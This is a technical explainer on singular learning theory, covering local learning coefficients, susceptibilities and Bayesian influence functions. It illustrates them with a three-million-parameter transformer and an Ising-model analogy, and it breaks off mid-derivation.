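# Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions: linking a neural network's structure to its training data

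## Background: loss geometry, learning coefficients and data attribution

Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions are two measurements that connect a trained neural network's internal structure to its training data. A susceptibility is the rate at which an average over the network's weights changes when the mix of training data shifts. A Bayesian influence function is the rate at which such an average changes when a single training example counts for more. Both come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which studies a model through the shape of its loss function near good solutions. Most of the applications to language models come from one group of researchers at Timaeus, a research organisation, and the University of Melbourne, and many of them concern the same small transformer.

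### Next-token loss and the posterior over weights

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens would have a loss of 8.5 at every position. Training adjusts the weights, the millions of numbers inside the network, to lower the average loss.

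The empirical loss, Lₙ(w), is the mean loss over n training samples for a network with weights w. The population loss, L(w), is the mean loss over the whole distribution that the samples come from. Nobody can compute L exactly, because nobody has the full distribution, but it is more natural for theory because one can shift the distribution slightly and ask how L changes, whereas Lₙ is defined for one fixed sample. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) therefore defines its quantities with L and uses Lₙ for computation.

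Ordinary training ends at a single setting of the weights. Singular learning theory works with a probability distribution over all settings, the posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w)) · φ(w)

Here φ is the prior, a distribution over weights chosen before any data are observed, and β is a positive number called the inverse temperature, a term from physics. With β = 1 and Lₙ in place of L, the formula gives the Bayesian posterior. Since n and β appear only as a product, raising β has the same effect as enlarging the dataset. If nβ is 20 and two weight settings have equal prior density, the one whose loss is 0.1 higher has a density lower by a factor of e², or about 7.

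Sampling from this distribution across the whole weight space of a real network is hopeless, and a researcher usually has a question about one trained checkpoint anyway. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, deal with both problems by using as prior a Gaussian bell centred on the trained weights w₀. With the empirical loss filled in, the density becomes

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²)

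where a larger γ keeps the samples closer to w₀. This is the local posterior. It puts most of its probability on weights that are near the trained ones and nearly as good.

### Why neural networks are singular

Much of classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which each setting of the weights yields different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how fast the predictions change as the weights move. The loss of a regular model curves upward in every direction around its lowest point, like a bowl. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model singular if it fails either condition.

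A neural network's weights can change without changing what it computes, as a single attention head shows. An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Its query and key matrices determine which positions it draws from, and only their product affects the result. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. In a head whose matrices have an inner dimension of 32, this alone gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss.

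At a minimum, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights) has a zero eigenvalue for each such direction, so it has no inverse. Much standard practice depends on that inverse. The Laplace approximation, for example, replaces the posterior with a bell curve whose width comes from the inverse Hessian. In *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*, Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2022) argue that neither this approximation nor division by the Hessian's determinant is appropriate for neural networks.

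The smallest useful example has two weights. Suppose a model predicts (u + v)x from an input x, and the right answer is always zero. For inputs with a mean square of 1, its mean squared error is

K(u, v) = (u + v)²

The error (u + v)² is zero at every point on the line v = −u. All four entries of its Hessian are 2, so the eigenvalues are 4 (across the line) and 0 (along it). The settings with an error below some small ε satisfy |u + v| < √ε and form a strip around the line. As ε shrinks, the strip's width shrinks in proportion to √ε, while its length inside any fixed disc hardly changes, so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2). For the bowl u² + v², the low-error region is a disc of radius √ε, with an area proportional to ε. The exponent is therefore 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the strip, although both functions have two parameters. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds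 1/2 to the exponent, and the direction along the line adds nothing.

### The local learning coefficient

The exponent in this example is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. For a general model, let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights near w₀ whose population loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, equal to 1 in all the examples here. In a regular model with d weights λ is always d/2, the same at every minimum. In a singular model it varies from place to place, and it depends on the data distribution as well. Lau and colleagues also give a reading in bits: when m is 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights once the tolerated error is halved. For the strip above that is half a bit. A low LLC means that the data leave the weights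 loosely constrained, and in that sense the model is simple.

The LLC depends little on how steep the basin is. For example, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues note that the quadratic loss aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃² has an LLC of 3/2 for any positive a, b and c.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) also covers losses that rise more slowly than a quadratic. The function w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/2, and w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/4. The Hessian at the origin is zero for both, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The LLC doesn't uniquely determine the shape of the loss either, since w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has a single minimum and the strip has a whole line of them, but both have an LLC of 1/2.

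Watanabe's free energy formula gives the LLC its role as a measure of complexity. For large n, minus the logarithm of the posterior mass around w₀ is roughly

nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n

so a region of weight space pays for its loss and also for its complexity, at different rates. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A but an LLC that is higher by 5. With few samples A holds most of the posterior. At around 4,200 samples the two terms balance, and beyond that B takes over, quite suddenly. Hoogland and colleagues took this picture of abrupt moves between regions as their model for what happens in training. It is an analogy, since gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and they present it as one.

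To estimate the LLC one measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander through the local posterior:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the local posterior − Lₙ(w₀))

The average comes from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which draws weights by taking noisy gradient steps. Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true coefficient is known from theory. For transumers, no true value is known to compare with. The theory also assumes that w₀ is a local minimum of the population loss, which a checkpoint halfway through training almost certainly is not. Estimates at such checkpoints are stable in practice, but it is not yet known why.

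The coefficient can also describe one part of a network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) choose a component, such as one attention head, and hold every other weight at its trained value. The volume V(ε) then covers only the component's weights, and its exponent is the weight-restricted LLC. They estimate it by running SGLD on only those weights. Given the doubts about absolute values, they rely on the ordering of the estimates, and expect a head with a higher estimate than another to have a higher true coefficient too.

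### The three-million-parameter transformer

Most of the evidence on susceptibilities began with a model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for their study of stages. It is an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and 3,355,016 parameters. "Attention-only" means that it has no MLP layers, which in most transformers process each position separately between rounds of attention. Its vocabulary is the GPT-2 vocabulary cut from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It was trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from a filtered part of the Pile, a large public collection of text for language models. The model is tiny by current standards, but the design is appealing because earlier interpretability research had already worked out much of what such models do.

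The notation 0:1 means head 1 in layer 0, with both counts starting at zero. Wang and colleagues sort the sixteen heads as follows.

| Type | Heads | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | attend to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | attends to the current token itself |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | continue a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same context |
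| Multigram, layer 1 | 1:0 to 1:5 | predict common sequences, with or without gaps |
| Multigram, layer 0 | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | as above, and feed the multigram heads of layer 1 |

The induction circuit connects previous-token heads to induction heads. Suppose the name "Dursley", which this tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", has appeared once, and the text has just reached "urs" again. At the earlier "ley", a previous-token head has stored the information that the preceding token was "urs". The induction head at the second "urs" uses this information to attend to the earlier "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. The circuit works for any repeated pair of tokens, whether or not the model has learned the name.

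A multigram is a frequent sequence that the network has memorised, and the multigram heads differ in which ones they store. Head 1:5 closes brackets and quotation marks. Head 1:3 completes constructions such as "neither … nor", and head 1:4 tends to store stock phrases from news reports.

These labels are later used to check new methods, so how they were assigned matters. Wang and colleagues ablated one head at a time, replacing its output with its average, and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. An automatic procedure then checked each token against a list of patterns, and the pattern that explained the largest share gave the head its label. The best-fitting pattern covers 98% of the tokens for 1:5, the bracket head, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7, with manual inspection filling in the rest. The labels for the induction heads and the bracket head are therefore reliable,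 while "multigram" is partly a catch-all for the remaining heads.

The weight-restricted LLC agrees fairly well with the sorting of heads by type. Heads of the same type have similarly shaped LLC curves over training, and a standard clustering algorithm given only these curves recovers the types. In layer 1, heads with higher values tend to have memorised more multigrams, while those with lower values tend to follow a short rule such as induction or bracket-matching.

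### Developmental stages

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training run at the plateaus of the whole network's LLC curve. They smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope came close to zero. Then they looked for changes in behaviour and structure that occurred between the boundaries.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
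| --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | 0–900 | the model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | it starts to use position, and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads form, and the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form, and prediction improves late in the context |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | no marked change found |

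The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, each with a different random start, so the boundaries are unlikely to be an accident of one run. In three of the five, LM5 split further. The stages match internal structure less closely than the table suggests. The heads that later make up the induction circuit begin to read from one another's output in LM2, before any measurable effect on attention patterns or predictions, and the previous-token heads keep strengthening through LM4. The fall of the LLC in LM3 also fits poorly with the free energy picture, whose standard case is a move towards lower loss and higher complexity. Hoogland and colleagues do not explain this fall.

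### From dating a change to tracing its source

A researcher who had only this model's LLC curve would know that something happened between steps 8,500 and 17,000, but not that the change was induction or which text had driven it. Those facts came from separate measurements, such as a score for how strongly a head attends to the earlier copy of a repeated token, and building that score required already knowing about induction heads. In LM5, the available scores showed nothing, and the curve alone did not indicate what the network was doing. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that a change still has to be interpreted after it is detected.

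Wang and colleagues narrowed the gap by also varying the data, estimating each head's LLC a second time on computer code from GitHub instead of the Pile. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical LLCs on the Pile at the end of training, but on code the LLC of 1:6 was clearly higher, which suggested that 1:6 had specialised in the repetitions typical of code. Ablation supported this, since the contexts most affected by removing 1:6 had more punctuation and special characters. On code, the LLC curve for 1:7 also reached its turning points several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6.

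This links a component to a kind of data, but the researcher has to propose the dataset first. Each new dataset needs its own round of sampling, because the local posterior depends on the data in the loss. Code was a sensible guess for an induction head, but there may be no such guess for a component whose function nobody suspects. A category as broad as "code" also doesn't identify which of its tokens matter.

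Training data attribution also connects a model to its data, by estimating how much each training example contributed to one thing the model does, such as its loss on a particular sentence. The direct method is to leave out one example, retrain, and compare the results. The small transformer saw 5 million contexts in training and took about six GPU-hours to train, so repeating this for every context would take about 30 million GPU-hours. Researchers therefore usually consider a small change in an example's weight instead. Every training example starts with a weight of 1 in the loss, and they estimate how fast the loss on the chosen sentence would change if one example's weight moved slightly away from 1. The classical influence function computes that rate from gradients and the inverse Hessian, but a singular model's Hessian has no inverse.

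## Susceptibility: how an average over weights responds to a change in the data

A magnet's response to a small field is also a rate of change, and physicists can compute it without inverting a matrix such as the Hessian. In a simple magnet, each atom has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Heat keeps flipping the spins, so an instrument measures the average of their sum M, the magnetisation. The magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which this average grows as an external field increases from zero.

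An arrangement of spins with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−βE), where β is the inverse temperature. A field of strength H lowers the energy of an arrangement with magnetization M by H·M, so arrangements with a large M become more likely. At H = 0, the average of any quantity A changes with H at the rate β · Cov[A, M]. The covariance Cov[A, M] is the average of A·M minus the product of their averages, and it is positive if A tends to be above its average when M is. This covariance depends only on how the magnet fluctuates without a field, so a physicist can predict the response without switching the field on.

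### A lattice with a wall

The Ising model, a standard toy model of a magnet, places spins on a grid and gives two neighbours a lower energy when they point the same way. Elliott and Murfet use it to show that covariances can reveal hidden structure. They took a 20 × 20 grid and removed all but one of the spins in a central column, which left a wall with a one-site gap between the left and right halves. The grid wraps around at its edges, so a longer route also connects the halves. They picked one probe spin in the left half and drew 20,000 arrangements at each of a range of temperatures. They then computed the covariance of the probe with the total spin of each half, a calculation that doesn't refer to the wall. Up to a factor of β, these covariances are the responses of the two halves to a field that acts only on the probe.

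At high temperature, with β below about 0.2, the spins are almost independent and both covariances are small. Between 0.3 and 0.4, the covariance with the left half grows quickly while the other stays low, and their ratio peaks above 25 near β = 0.35. These two covariances alone are then enough to infer that the probe is on the left. Near β = 0.44, the whole lattice begins to align, correlations pass through the gap, and the ratio falls towards 1, so the covariances no longer reveal the wall even though it is still there. How much structure the covariances reveal therefore depends on the temperature, or on nβ for a neural network.

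At still larger β, both covariances collapse, which is an artefact of the simulation. The sampler gets stuck with nearly all spins pointing one way and never reaches the mirror-image arrangements. Elliott and Murfet compare this to sampling around one trained checkpoint, where the sampler also explores a single basin.

They then built a table of responses. The new grid has closed edges, and a horizontal wall, this time without a gap, divides its right half into a top and a bottom room. The rooms connect only through the open region on the left. With two probes in each of the three regions and β = 0.44, every probe had its largest covariance, between about 25 and 41, with its own region. A probe in one room had a covariance of 0 to 1 with the other room and 11 to 16 with the open region. In the open region, the upper probe had a covariance of about 15 with the top room and 3 with the bottom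 one, while the lower probe had about 4 and 13. The table therefore shows which region each probe is in and gives some indication of where it sits within that region. The network version of this table is the response matrix, with data as rows and components as columns.

### Shifting the data instead of the field

In a network the weights take the place of the spins, the population loss L takes the place of the energy, and a change in the data takes the place of the field. Let q be the training distribution and q′ a probe distribution, for example code from GitHub. For h between 0 and 1, the mixture is

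q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

At h = 0.1, nine samples in ten come from the training distribution and one comes from GitHub. Since the population loss is an average over the data, it mixes in the same proportions:

L_h(w) = (1 − h)L(w) + hL′(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w), with ΔL = L′ − L

Here L′ is the loss on the probe distribution, so ΔL(w) is how much higher the loss at weights w is on the probe data than on the training data.

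Now choose an observable f, which can be any number computed from the weights. Write ⟨f⟩_h for its average over the posterior with L_h in place of L. The susceptibility of f to the shift towards q′ is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨f⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0

The mixture is the usual choice of path, but *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the definition to any family of distributions that depends smoothly on h.

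### Why no retraining is needed

The definition looks as if it required a second posterior, for slightly shifted data. Baker and colleagues show that the original one is enough. Write the average as a fraction, ⟨f⟩_h = N(h)/Z(h), where φ is the prior:

N(h) = ∫ f(w) exp(−nβL_h(w)) φ(w) dw

Z(h) = ∫ exp(−nβL_h(w)) φ(w) dw

The shift h appears only in the exponent, so differentiating at h = 0 brings down a factor of −nβΔL(w) inside each integral. After division by Z(0), the integrals become averages over the unshifted posterior:

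N′(0)/Z(0) = −nβ⟨f·ΔL⟩

Z′(0)/Z(0) = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩

By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z). Substituting gives

d⟨f⟩_h/dh = −nβ⟨f·ΔL⟩ + nβ⟨f⟩⟨ΔL⟩ = −nβ · Cov[f, ΔL]

and division by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov[f, ΔL]

The minus sign appears because the shift multiplies the posterior density at w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), up to normalisation, so weights with high loss on the probe data become less likely. If f is high at those weights, its average falls.

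A single set of weights sampled from the original posterior therefore works for every probe distribution, as long as one can evaluate the losses. The identity holds for both singular and regular models. In physics, it is strictly called the static fluctuation–response relation (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026), although many people call it the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet trace a statistical version to Gustafson's 1996 work on the sensitivity of posterior averages. When f is the loss on one query and the change in the data is extra weight on one example, the covariance gives the Bayesian influence function.

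A susceptibility can be computed without retraining, but it describes how the posterior responds, and gradient descent on the shifted data may behave differently. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) studies the response to training by continuing to train a network and recording what it does. It first compares the variability between independent continuations with the differences between checkpoints. A susceptibility involves no continued training, so the framework offers no equivalent check on whether the response is reproducible.

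### The component observable

To study one part of a network, one needs an observable that depends on that part. Split the weights w into v, those inside a component C, and u, all the others, with trained values v₀ and u₀. The component observable is the increase in loss when v moves and u stays where it is:

f_C = L(u₀, v) − L(u₀, v₀)

Baker and colleagues write this as a function on the whole weight space by multiplying it by a Dirac delta, δ(u − u₀), which restricts any integral to u = u₀. Averages that contain f_C then run over the component's weights only. The average of ΔL on its own has no delta and still runs over all the weights. The form that researchers compute is

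χ_C = −( ⟨f_C · ΔL⟩_C − ⟨f_C⟩_C · ⟨ΔL⟩ )

where ⟨ ⟩_C is an average with only the component's weights free. The exact definition has one more factor in front, the posterior density at u₀, which nobody computes. It does not depend on the probe data, so it rescales all of a component's values equally.

Because the two kinds of average differ, χ_C contains both a covariance within the component and a second term, ⟨f_C⟩_C multiplied by the difference between ⟨ΔL⟩ and ⟨ΔL⟩_C. For given probe data, the same ⟨ΔL⟩ enters χ_C for every component, so the definition itself creates some similarity between the components' susceptibilities.

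The observable f_C is chosen because nβ⟨f_C⟩_C is the usual estimate of the component's weight-restricted local learning coefficient (LLC). Baker and colleagues therefore describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of that LLC as the data shift. This description is exact only if the loss inside the observable shifts with the data. In χ_C that loss remains the original L, so the susceptibility uses the original loss to measure how the posterior moves.

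### One token at a time

A dataset such as GitHub contains many different patterns, and the probe distribution can be much narrower. If it consists of a single next token y in a single context x, then L′ is just the loss on that token, ℓ_xy = −log p(y|x, w), and the per-token susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov[f_C, ℓ_xy − L]

Averaging these values over pairs (x, y) from any q′ gives the susceptibility to q′. Covariance is linear, so the average can move inside it, where ℓ_xy − L averages to L′ − L = ΔL. Over the training distribution q, the average is zero. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) use this to justify a simple interpretation of the per-token value. They form q′ by mixing q, with weight 1 − ε, and a single pair (x, y), with weight ε. The part from q contributes zero, so the susceptibility to this q′ is ε · χ_xy, the response to making one token slightly more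 frequent in one context.

Baker and colleagues checked the averaging on the three-million-parameter transformer. They had estimated the susceptibility to each dataset using a blend in which that dataset made up only 10%, so the average per-token value should be ten times that estimate. Across all heads and datasets, the fitted slope was 9.794, with a correlation of 0.958. Both quantities follow from the same definition, so the close agreement is mainly evidence that the sampling works well.

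A component's dataset susceptibility can be near zero even when the component responds to the data, because positive and negative per-token values can cancel. For head 0:0 on general web text, the positive values added up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000.

### A worked example

A model with a single weight w can show what susceptibilities mean. Suppose the overall loss is L = kw²/2, with the trained weight at w = 0, and the loss on a particular token is ℓ = cw²/2 plus a constant, which doesn't affect covariances. The number c describes how steeply the token's loss rises as w moves away from 0, and k is the average of c over the training data. The component is the whole model, so f_C = L.

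With a flat prior the posterior is a bell curve around zero with variance 1/(nβk). Then

χ = −Cov[kw²/2, (c − k)w²/2] = −(k(c − k)/4) · Var(w²)

For a bell curve centred on zero, the variance of w² is twice the square of the variance of w, here 2/(nβk)². Therefore

χ = −(c − k) / (2k(nβ)²)

With nβ = 30 and k = 1, this is −(c − 1)/1,800. Elliott and Murfet's general formula for losses with an invertible Hessian gives the same answer. The last column below is the covariance with the token's own loss, without subtracting L from that loss.

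| c | Token's loss as w leaves 0 | Susceptibility | −Cov[f_C, ℓ] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | rises three times as fast as the average | −0.0011 | −0.0017 |
| 1 | rises like the average | 0 | −0.00056 |
| 0 | does not change | +0.00056 | 0 |
| −1 | falls | +0.0011 | +0.00056 |

In the row for c = 0, the susceptibility is positive even though the weight has no effect on the token. Making this token more frequent makes the tokens that do depend on the weight less frequent, so the posterior widens and the average of L rises. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) has an exact parallel, a one-parameter automaton that reads strings of up to T symbols and whose parameter matters only for strings of length T. To leading order, all the shorter strings have the same positive susceptibility, and the longest has a negative one.

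The example also shows that the susceptibility differs from the rate of change of the LLC. A quadratic loss in one weight has an LLC of 1/2 however steep it is, so shifting towards tokens with c = 3 doesn't change the LLC, but the susceptibility multiplied by (nβ)² is −1. The shift makes the loss steeper and the posterior narrower, and these effects cancel in the LLC because it depends on both, while the susceptibility includes only the narrowing.

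### Small shifts and real ones

A susceptibility is a derivative, so it only approximates the effect of a finite change to the dataset. In the example, the average of f_C before any shift is 1/60, or 0.0167. For a 10% share of tokens with c = 3, the derivative predicts a change of nβ · χ · h = 30 × (−0.0011) × 0.1, or −0.0033. In the exact calculation, L becomes 1.2w²/2 and the average falls to 1/72, a change of −0.0028. The predicted change is too large by a fifth at h = 0.1, but by only 2% at h = 0.01.

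In that calculation, the trained weight stays at the minimum of the mixed loss. Suppose instead that the token's loss is 3(w − 0.5)²/2, which is lowest at w = 0.5. The susceptibility is still −0.0011, because w and w² have no covariance under a symmetric bell curve. But at h = 0.1 the minimum of the mixed loss moves to w = 0.125, and the average of f_C rises by 0.0050 to 0.0217, whereas the negative derivative implies a fall.

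Baker and colleagues used blends with 10% probe data because a checkpoint may not be a minimum for data very different from the training distribution. The blend keeps the endpoint closer to the original distribution, but it changes the derivative only by multiplying every value by 0.1. The covariance identity does not need the checkpoint to be a minimum, though the assumption matters for the connection to the LLC. The moved minimum also shows why a susceptibility may poorly predict the effect of a sizeable change in the data.

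The slope of the token's loss drops out of the derivative only because L is exactly quadratic here. Elliott and Murfet's formula has a second term, which combines this slope with the third derivatives of L and gives the most influence to directions in which the loss is flat. They regard the structured susceptibilities in the small transformer as direct evidence that these third derivatives are not zero, because, they argue, the curvature term averages to zero over the data and contains no information about which tokens depend on which directions. But a term that averages to zero can still differ from token to token, as the table shows, so this structure is weaker evidence than they suggest.

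### Expression and suppression

Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of a standardized susceptibility mechanistically. The susceptibility is negative if small changes to a component's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less likely after x. The component then expresses the continuation, which means that in its trained state it helps to predict y. If those changes tend to make y more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the component suppresses the continuation, either by favouring another token or by lowering the probability of y.

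For a head that closes brackets, we would expect a negative value at a correct closing bracket and perhaps a positive one where the text continues with a word instead. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, point out that a change in the weights can improve predictions on code and worsen them on poetry while the total loss hardly changes. Per-token values can reveal such trade-offs.

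Researchers first standardize the raw values for each component by subtracting the mean over the sampled tokens and dividing by the standard deviation. The division cancels the uncomputed factor in front of χ_C and puts all components on one scale. The subtraction removes the part of the susceptibility that doesn't depend on the token, as Baker and colleagues say, but it also removes the average of the part that does. If the tokens come from the training distribution, the mean is already zero and the subtraction changes nothing.

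In the worked example, suppose a third of the tokens have c = 3 and the rest have c = 0, which gives the required average of k = 1. After standardization, the values are −1.41 and +0.71. Two thirds of the tokens would count as suppressed by a weight that has no effect on them. The sign is therefore relative to the average token. A negative value means the component supports this continuation more than it supports a typical one, while a positive value may mean opposition or just less support than usual. In this example, the covariance with the token's own loss, in the table's last column, would distinguish the two.

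Gordon and colleagues also subtract each token's mean across components. This makes their values relative to the other components too, so a positive value is even less direct evidence that a component opposes a token.

### Comparison with ablation and direct effects on output scores

Ablating a head also connects it to individual tokens, but ablation makes one large change to the head's output. A susceptibility summarises many small changes to the head's weights, mostly ones that keep the overall loss low, and relates the loss on a token to the loss on everything else. The two methods can easily give different results, since a head may be indispensable for predicting a token even though small changes to its weights barely affect the loss on that token.

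Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with the effects of ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, for heads 0:0 and 1:2 on GitHub code and on mathematics problems. The correlation was negligible in all four cases. In a passage of legal text, repeated pairs of tokens had distinctly positive susceptibilities for head 1:4 but did not show up in the ablation results. Baker and colleagues conclude that susceptibilities are not redundant. The legal passage supports this conclusion better than the correlations, because noise would also produce a low correlation, whereas the extra signal in the passage follows a recognisable pattern.

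They also looked for a link between susceptibilities and each head's direct effects on the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Multiplying a head's output matrix by the matrix that produces the logits shows which tokens the head can promote directly. If expressing a token meant promoting it directly, tokens with negative susceptibilities should have positive direct effects. The relation was very weak across all the heads, and its sign was inconsistent. The test was fairly coarse, since it averaged each token's susceptibility over all the token's contexts and its direct effect over all the columns of the head's output matrix. It rules out a simple rule that holds for a token in every context, but it could have missed a relation that depends on context, and a head's behaviour varies mostly with context.

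### Which magnitudes are comparable

The size of a susceptibility depends on how far apart q and q′ are, and on the units of h. If the probe distribution is redefined as the training distribution with 10% GitHub code mixed in, every value for GitHub shrinks by a factor of ten, although neither the model nor the code has changed. A dataset that resembles the training mixture will tend to have small values for all heads, and a very unusual one can have large values for that reason alone. A head can therefore respond more strongly to mathematics than to legal text without having specialised in mathematics, so Baker and colleagues warn against comparing magnitudes across data shifts.

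Raw magnitudes are not comparable across components either, because of the factor that nobody computes. They also depend on the sampling temperature. In the worked example, lowering nβ from 30 to 3 makes every susceptibility 100 times larger. After standardization, one can compare the components' profiles, meaning which tokens lie far above or below a component's average, and by how many standard deviations. For whole datasets, it is more informative to compare heads for the same shift. If one head's standardized value for GitHub is far below those of the others, the distance between GitHub and the training data cannot explain the difference, since that distance is the same for every head.

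## Bayesian influence: how the weight of one example affects the loss on another

A susceptibility connects part of a network to some data, whereas training data attribution connects a training example to the model's loss on another text, called the query. The classical influence function and the Bayesian influence function (BIF) are both derivatives of the query's loss with respect to the example's weight. The classical function uses the loss at the single best setting of the network's parameters, while the BIF uses the loss averaged over the posterior.

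### The classical influence function

Give each training example i a weight ρᵢ in the total training loss:

S(w) = ρ₁ℓ₁(w) + … + ρₙℓₙ(w)

Here ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i for a network with weights w. In ordinary training every ρᵢ is 1, and S is n times the empirical loss Lₙ. Suppose training ends at a minimum w*, where the gradient of S is zero, and the Hessian H of S has an inverse there. If ρᵢ rises slightly, the minimum moves, but the gradient must be zero at the new minimum as well. Differentiating this condition with respect to ρᵢ gives

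∇ℓᵢ(w*) + H · dw*/dρᵢ = 0

and therefore dw*/dρᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(w*). By the chain rule, the loss on a query q changes at the rate

IF(i, q) = −∇ℓ_q(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*)

The gradients measure how steeply the two losses change around w*. The inverse Hessian gives more influence to flat directions, in which a small change in the data moves the minimum a long way. Removing the example lowers ρᵢ from 1 to 0, so the linear estimate of the change in the query's loss is −IF(i, q).

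An example helps if its influence is negative, since extra weight on it then lowers the query's loss, and hurts if its influence is positive. Other sign conventions are common. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reduces the example's weight instead of raising it, which flips the sign. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the query's log-likelihood instead of its loss, so helpful examples have positive scores.

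The formula comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Neural networks violate both of its assumptions. They are singular, so the Hessian H has no inverse, and training tends to stop before it reaches a minimum, at a point where H may have negative eigenvalues.

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + γI, adding a positive number γ to every eigenvalue. This acts as a penalty on moving away from w*. A large enough γ makes the matrix invertible, but Sindlinger and colleagues point to earlier work showing that such fixes also change what the formula estimates. The result may no longer approximate the effect of removing an example and retraining.

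The size of the Hessian H is also a problem. Even for the three-million-parameter transformer, H has more than 11 trillion entries, so in practice researchers approximate it without writing it out in full.

### Replacing the minimum with an average

The BIF starts from the posterior proportional to exp(−S(w))φ(w), where φ is the prior. Since ρᵢ appears only in the exponent, the derivation that turned a susceptibility into a covariance works here too:

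BIF(i, q) = d⟨ℓ_q⟩/dρᵢ = −Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓ_q]

If the parameter settings that have high loss on the example also tend to have high loss on the query, the covariance between the two losses is positive and the BIF is negative. Giving the example more weight makes those settings less likely, which lowers the expected loss on the query. The formula contains no Hessian or gradients, so zero curvature is not a problem.

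The BIF is symmetric, so example A influences the loss on B as much as B influences the loss on A. An example's influence on its own loss is minus the variance of that loss, so giving an example more weight can never raise the average loss on it.

Bayesian statisticians knew the identity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017) prove it for any smooth change to a posterior, provided that differentiating under the integral sign is valid, and list versions going back to 1986. Statisticians in their field, robust Bayes, use it to measure how much a conclusion depends on debatable choices such as the prior. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan mostly use it in the other direction. They work with a fast approximation to the posterior that tends to understate variances, and they use its derivatives to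 recover the covariances.

*W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) studies the matrix W of posterior covariances between the log-likelihoods of pairs of observations. Because each loss is a negative log-likelihood, the covariance between two losses equals the covariance between the corresponding log-likelihoods, so the BIFs between training examples are the entries of −W. Iba treats W as a kernel, a measure of similarity between observations, and shows that a modified Fisher kernel approximates it. The Fisher kernel compares observations using the gradients of their log-likelihoods, much as the classical influence function does.

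These results concern the full posterior, but Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, take the covariance over the local posterior around one trained checkpoint. This local BIF makes sense at any checkpoint, even one that isn't a minimum. They estimate it with SGLD, recording the loss on every example and query at each draw, so one run gives the influence of every example on every query.

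### The damped formula as a first approximation

Near w*, one can expand each loss into a linear term, a quadratic term and so on. Assume that w* is a minimum and that the local posterior with β = 1 is close to a bell curve. Its covariance matrix is then Σ = (H + γI)⁻¹, where γ is the strength of the pull towards w*. The linear terms alone give

BIF(i, q) ≈ −∇ℓ_q(w*)ᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*)

which is exactly the damped classical formula. The two quadratic terms add a correction for curvature:

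−½ tr(H_q Σ Hᵢ Σ)

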